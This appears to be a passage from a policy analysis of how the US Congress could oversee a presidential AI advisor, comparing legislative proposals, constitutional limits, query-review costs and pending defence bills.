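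Requiring more approvers prevents abuse more effectively when they judge independently. Suppose any one approver would wrongly pass an abusive question one time in five. Three independent approvers would all pass it 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent of the time. If the president had picked all three for their loyalty, they would tend to agree, and the figure would stay close to 20 per cent. Extra approvers also block more legitimate questions. If each independently refused one legitimate question in twenty, the three together would block about 14 per cent.

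American nuclear launch rules are also an incomplete model, because they require two people to carry out an order but let the president give it alone. Copied exactly for a national AI advisor, they would restrain the analysts but let the president ask it anything.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a board of technical experts oversee such a project. Congress would give the board binding authority over key decisions, particularly training a new model or expanding what a system may do. Staff could raise safety concerns anonymously through a dissent channel, with a representative arguing their case. Forethought proposes writing a template before a crisis, with governing boards drawn from several groups, mandatory outside audits and clauses that end the project's authority after a set time.

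A board with binding powers would be hard to keep independent under current American law. If it belonged to the executive, the president could probably dismiss its members under *Trump v. Slaughter*. If it belonged to Congress, it would conflict with *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), which held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. Neither the president nor Congress can dismiss judges at will, but Congress would have to give them legal questions to decide, as it did with the FISA court.

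Presidents would also argue that Congress cannot regulate how they seek advice on national security. The Supreme Court's best-known ruling on the subject, *Youngstown* (1952), favours Congress. It stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he defies the will of Congress.

But the Court has been more cautious about laws that regulate advice to the president. A 1972 law requires many committees that advise the government to meet in public. In *Public Citizen* (1989), the justices read it as not covering the American Bar Association committee that assessed potential judges for the president, partly to avoid deciding whether Congress could regulate such advice. A law about which agency records an AI advisor may search would therefore be safer from constitutional challenge than one about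 what the president may ask it.

### One approval, a million questions

The table applies the proposals to the three test questions.

| Proposal | Written for | Destabilising a foreign currency | Defeating a bill's opponents | Finding likely leakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeks | Mainly lethal or diplomatically dangerous tools | One determination for the whole advisor, with no notice of the question | Forbidden, if the advisor counts as high-risk | Probably missed |
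| O'Keefe | AI in policing, prosecution and domestic intelligence | Missed | Missed, unless Congress adds politics to the list | Unlawful until Congress approves |
| Patell and Guest | Covert attacks and AI-derived weapons | Earlier and wider notice once the president approves a covert plan | Missed | Missed |
| Malik and colleagues | Autonomous cyber weapons | Notice only if the plan uses such a weapon | Missed | Missed |
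| Harris and Harris | A government superintelligence | A second person sees it, if the rule applies | The same | The same |

Deeks told Lawfare that she thinks of high-risk national security AI primarily as tools that can inflict lethal harm. An advisor might still qualify as high-risk under her draft, because its discovery could damage America's relations with other countries. The draft's ban on influencing domestic politics would then cover the question about the bill, which the other laws don't. Read literally, the ban would forbid an official to ask for help with a speech as well as for a list of senators' private weaknesses, so Congress would have to narrow it.

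The leaker question closely resembles the example that worries O'Keefe. He imagines a system that combines records the government already lawfully holds to identify suspects, which a malicious government could use against its opponents. An agency could misuse his exemption for testing by running the search on its real staff and calling it a test. Congress could prevent most of this misuse by requiring tests to use invented records.

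Most of these rules apply to a system as a whole, which matters more for an advisor than for other tools. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage can do little else, so a legislator who approves it knows roughly what she has approved. Approving an advisor would cover uses as different as drafting a speech, planning how to corrupt a central bank and listing resentful employees.

One advantage of approving a system is that legislators can try it first. O'Keefe wants members of Congress to have a secure place to use prototypes. They could enter all three test questions, see whether the advisor declined to compile private weaknesses, and make refusal a condition of approval. But an official could later request the same material in harmless-looking pieces. O'Keefe has also argued that government AI should be built to follow the law, but accepts that clever systems will find gaps in it.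 For example, searching lawfully held records for leakers may not break any law.

The approved system would also go out of date. Anthropic moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 between June and November 2026, while Congress passes its defence bill only once a year. O'Keefe would let Congress authorise some kinds of update in advance, such as security fixes, and prohibit others, such as adapting the software to riskier uses. This distinction is difficult to apply to an advisor, because a generally more capable model is also better at the riskier uses.

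Checking each use would take relatively few staff. At two minutes a question, reviewing a million questions a year would take about 33,000 hours, or the work of about 19 people. At ten minutes each, it would take about 93 people. The harder problems are that officials would have to wait for each answer, and that a reviewer who saw questions one at a time could miss a plan spread over twenty of them.

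O'Keefe's scheme could combine the two approaches, because a law approving a system could also limit who used it and for what purposes. Congress could then require a second person's consent only for a small class of requests, such as those for damaging information about identifiable Americans. The other proposals would need more rewriting to combine the approaches.

### What Congress is considering

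Forethought recommends putting such rules into the annual defence and intelligence authorisation bills, because Congress has to pass these bills and sets a lower bar for adding provisions to them. The defence bill for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Patell and Guest note that its duties include proposing guardrails against the misuse of advanced AI. The committee sits inside the Pentagon, so it is not oversight in the sense used here.

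The bill for fiscal 2027 was still unfinished in mid-November. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes its future as uncertain, mainly because of disagreements over total spending and Iran. In October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, urged Congress to use the bill to set rules for military AI.

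A member's June amendment to the bill, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), comes near the subject of a national AI advisor. It would have the Pentagon prepare for artificial general intelligence, defined as systems that match or exceed human experts in a wide range of fields, including persuasion. The department would assess whether to create a centralised, highly secure project to build such a system, examine its chain of command, and report to the armed services committees within 180 days and then every year. The text is mostly about China and the theft of American models. The committees would learn how the Pentagon might organise a project, but they would have no right to know how anyone used the resulting system, and the text does not mention the intelligence committees.

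A joint committee on AI has some support. Lau and colleagues report that Senator Chris Van Hollen had backed one, but on 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over him. Schumer has not said where he stands. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions, the behaviour Amy Zegart blamed for weak oversight of intelligence.

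Congress may have more immediate influence through funding. The administration has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. It wants the money through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Pentagon says this gives it more flexibility for large one-time investments. Republican appropriators in the House called the approach "risky and uncoordinated". A one-time grant would also deprive them of the chance to attach conditions each year, such as a requirement to keep and share a query log. If Republicans do not pass the package before January, it will need Democratic votes in both houses.
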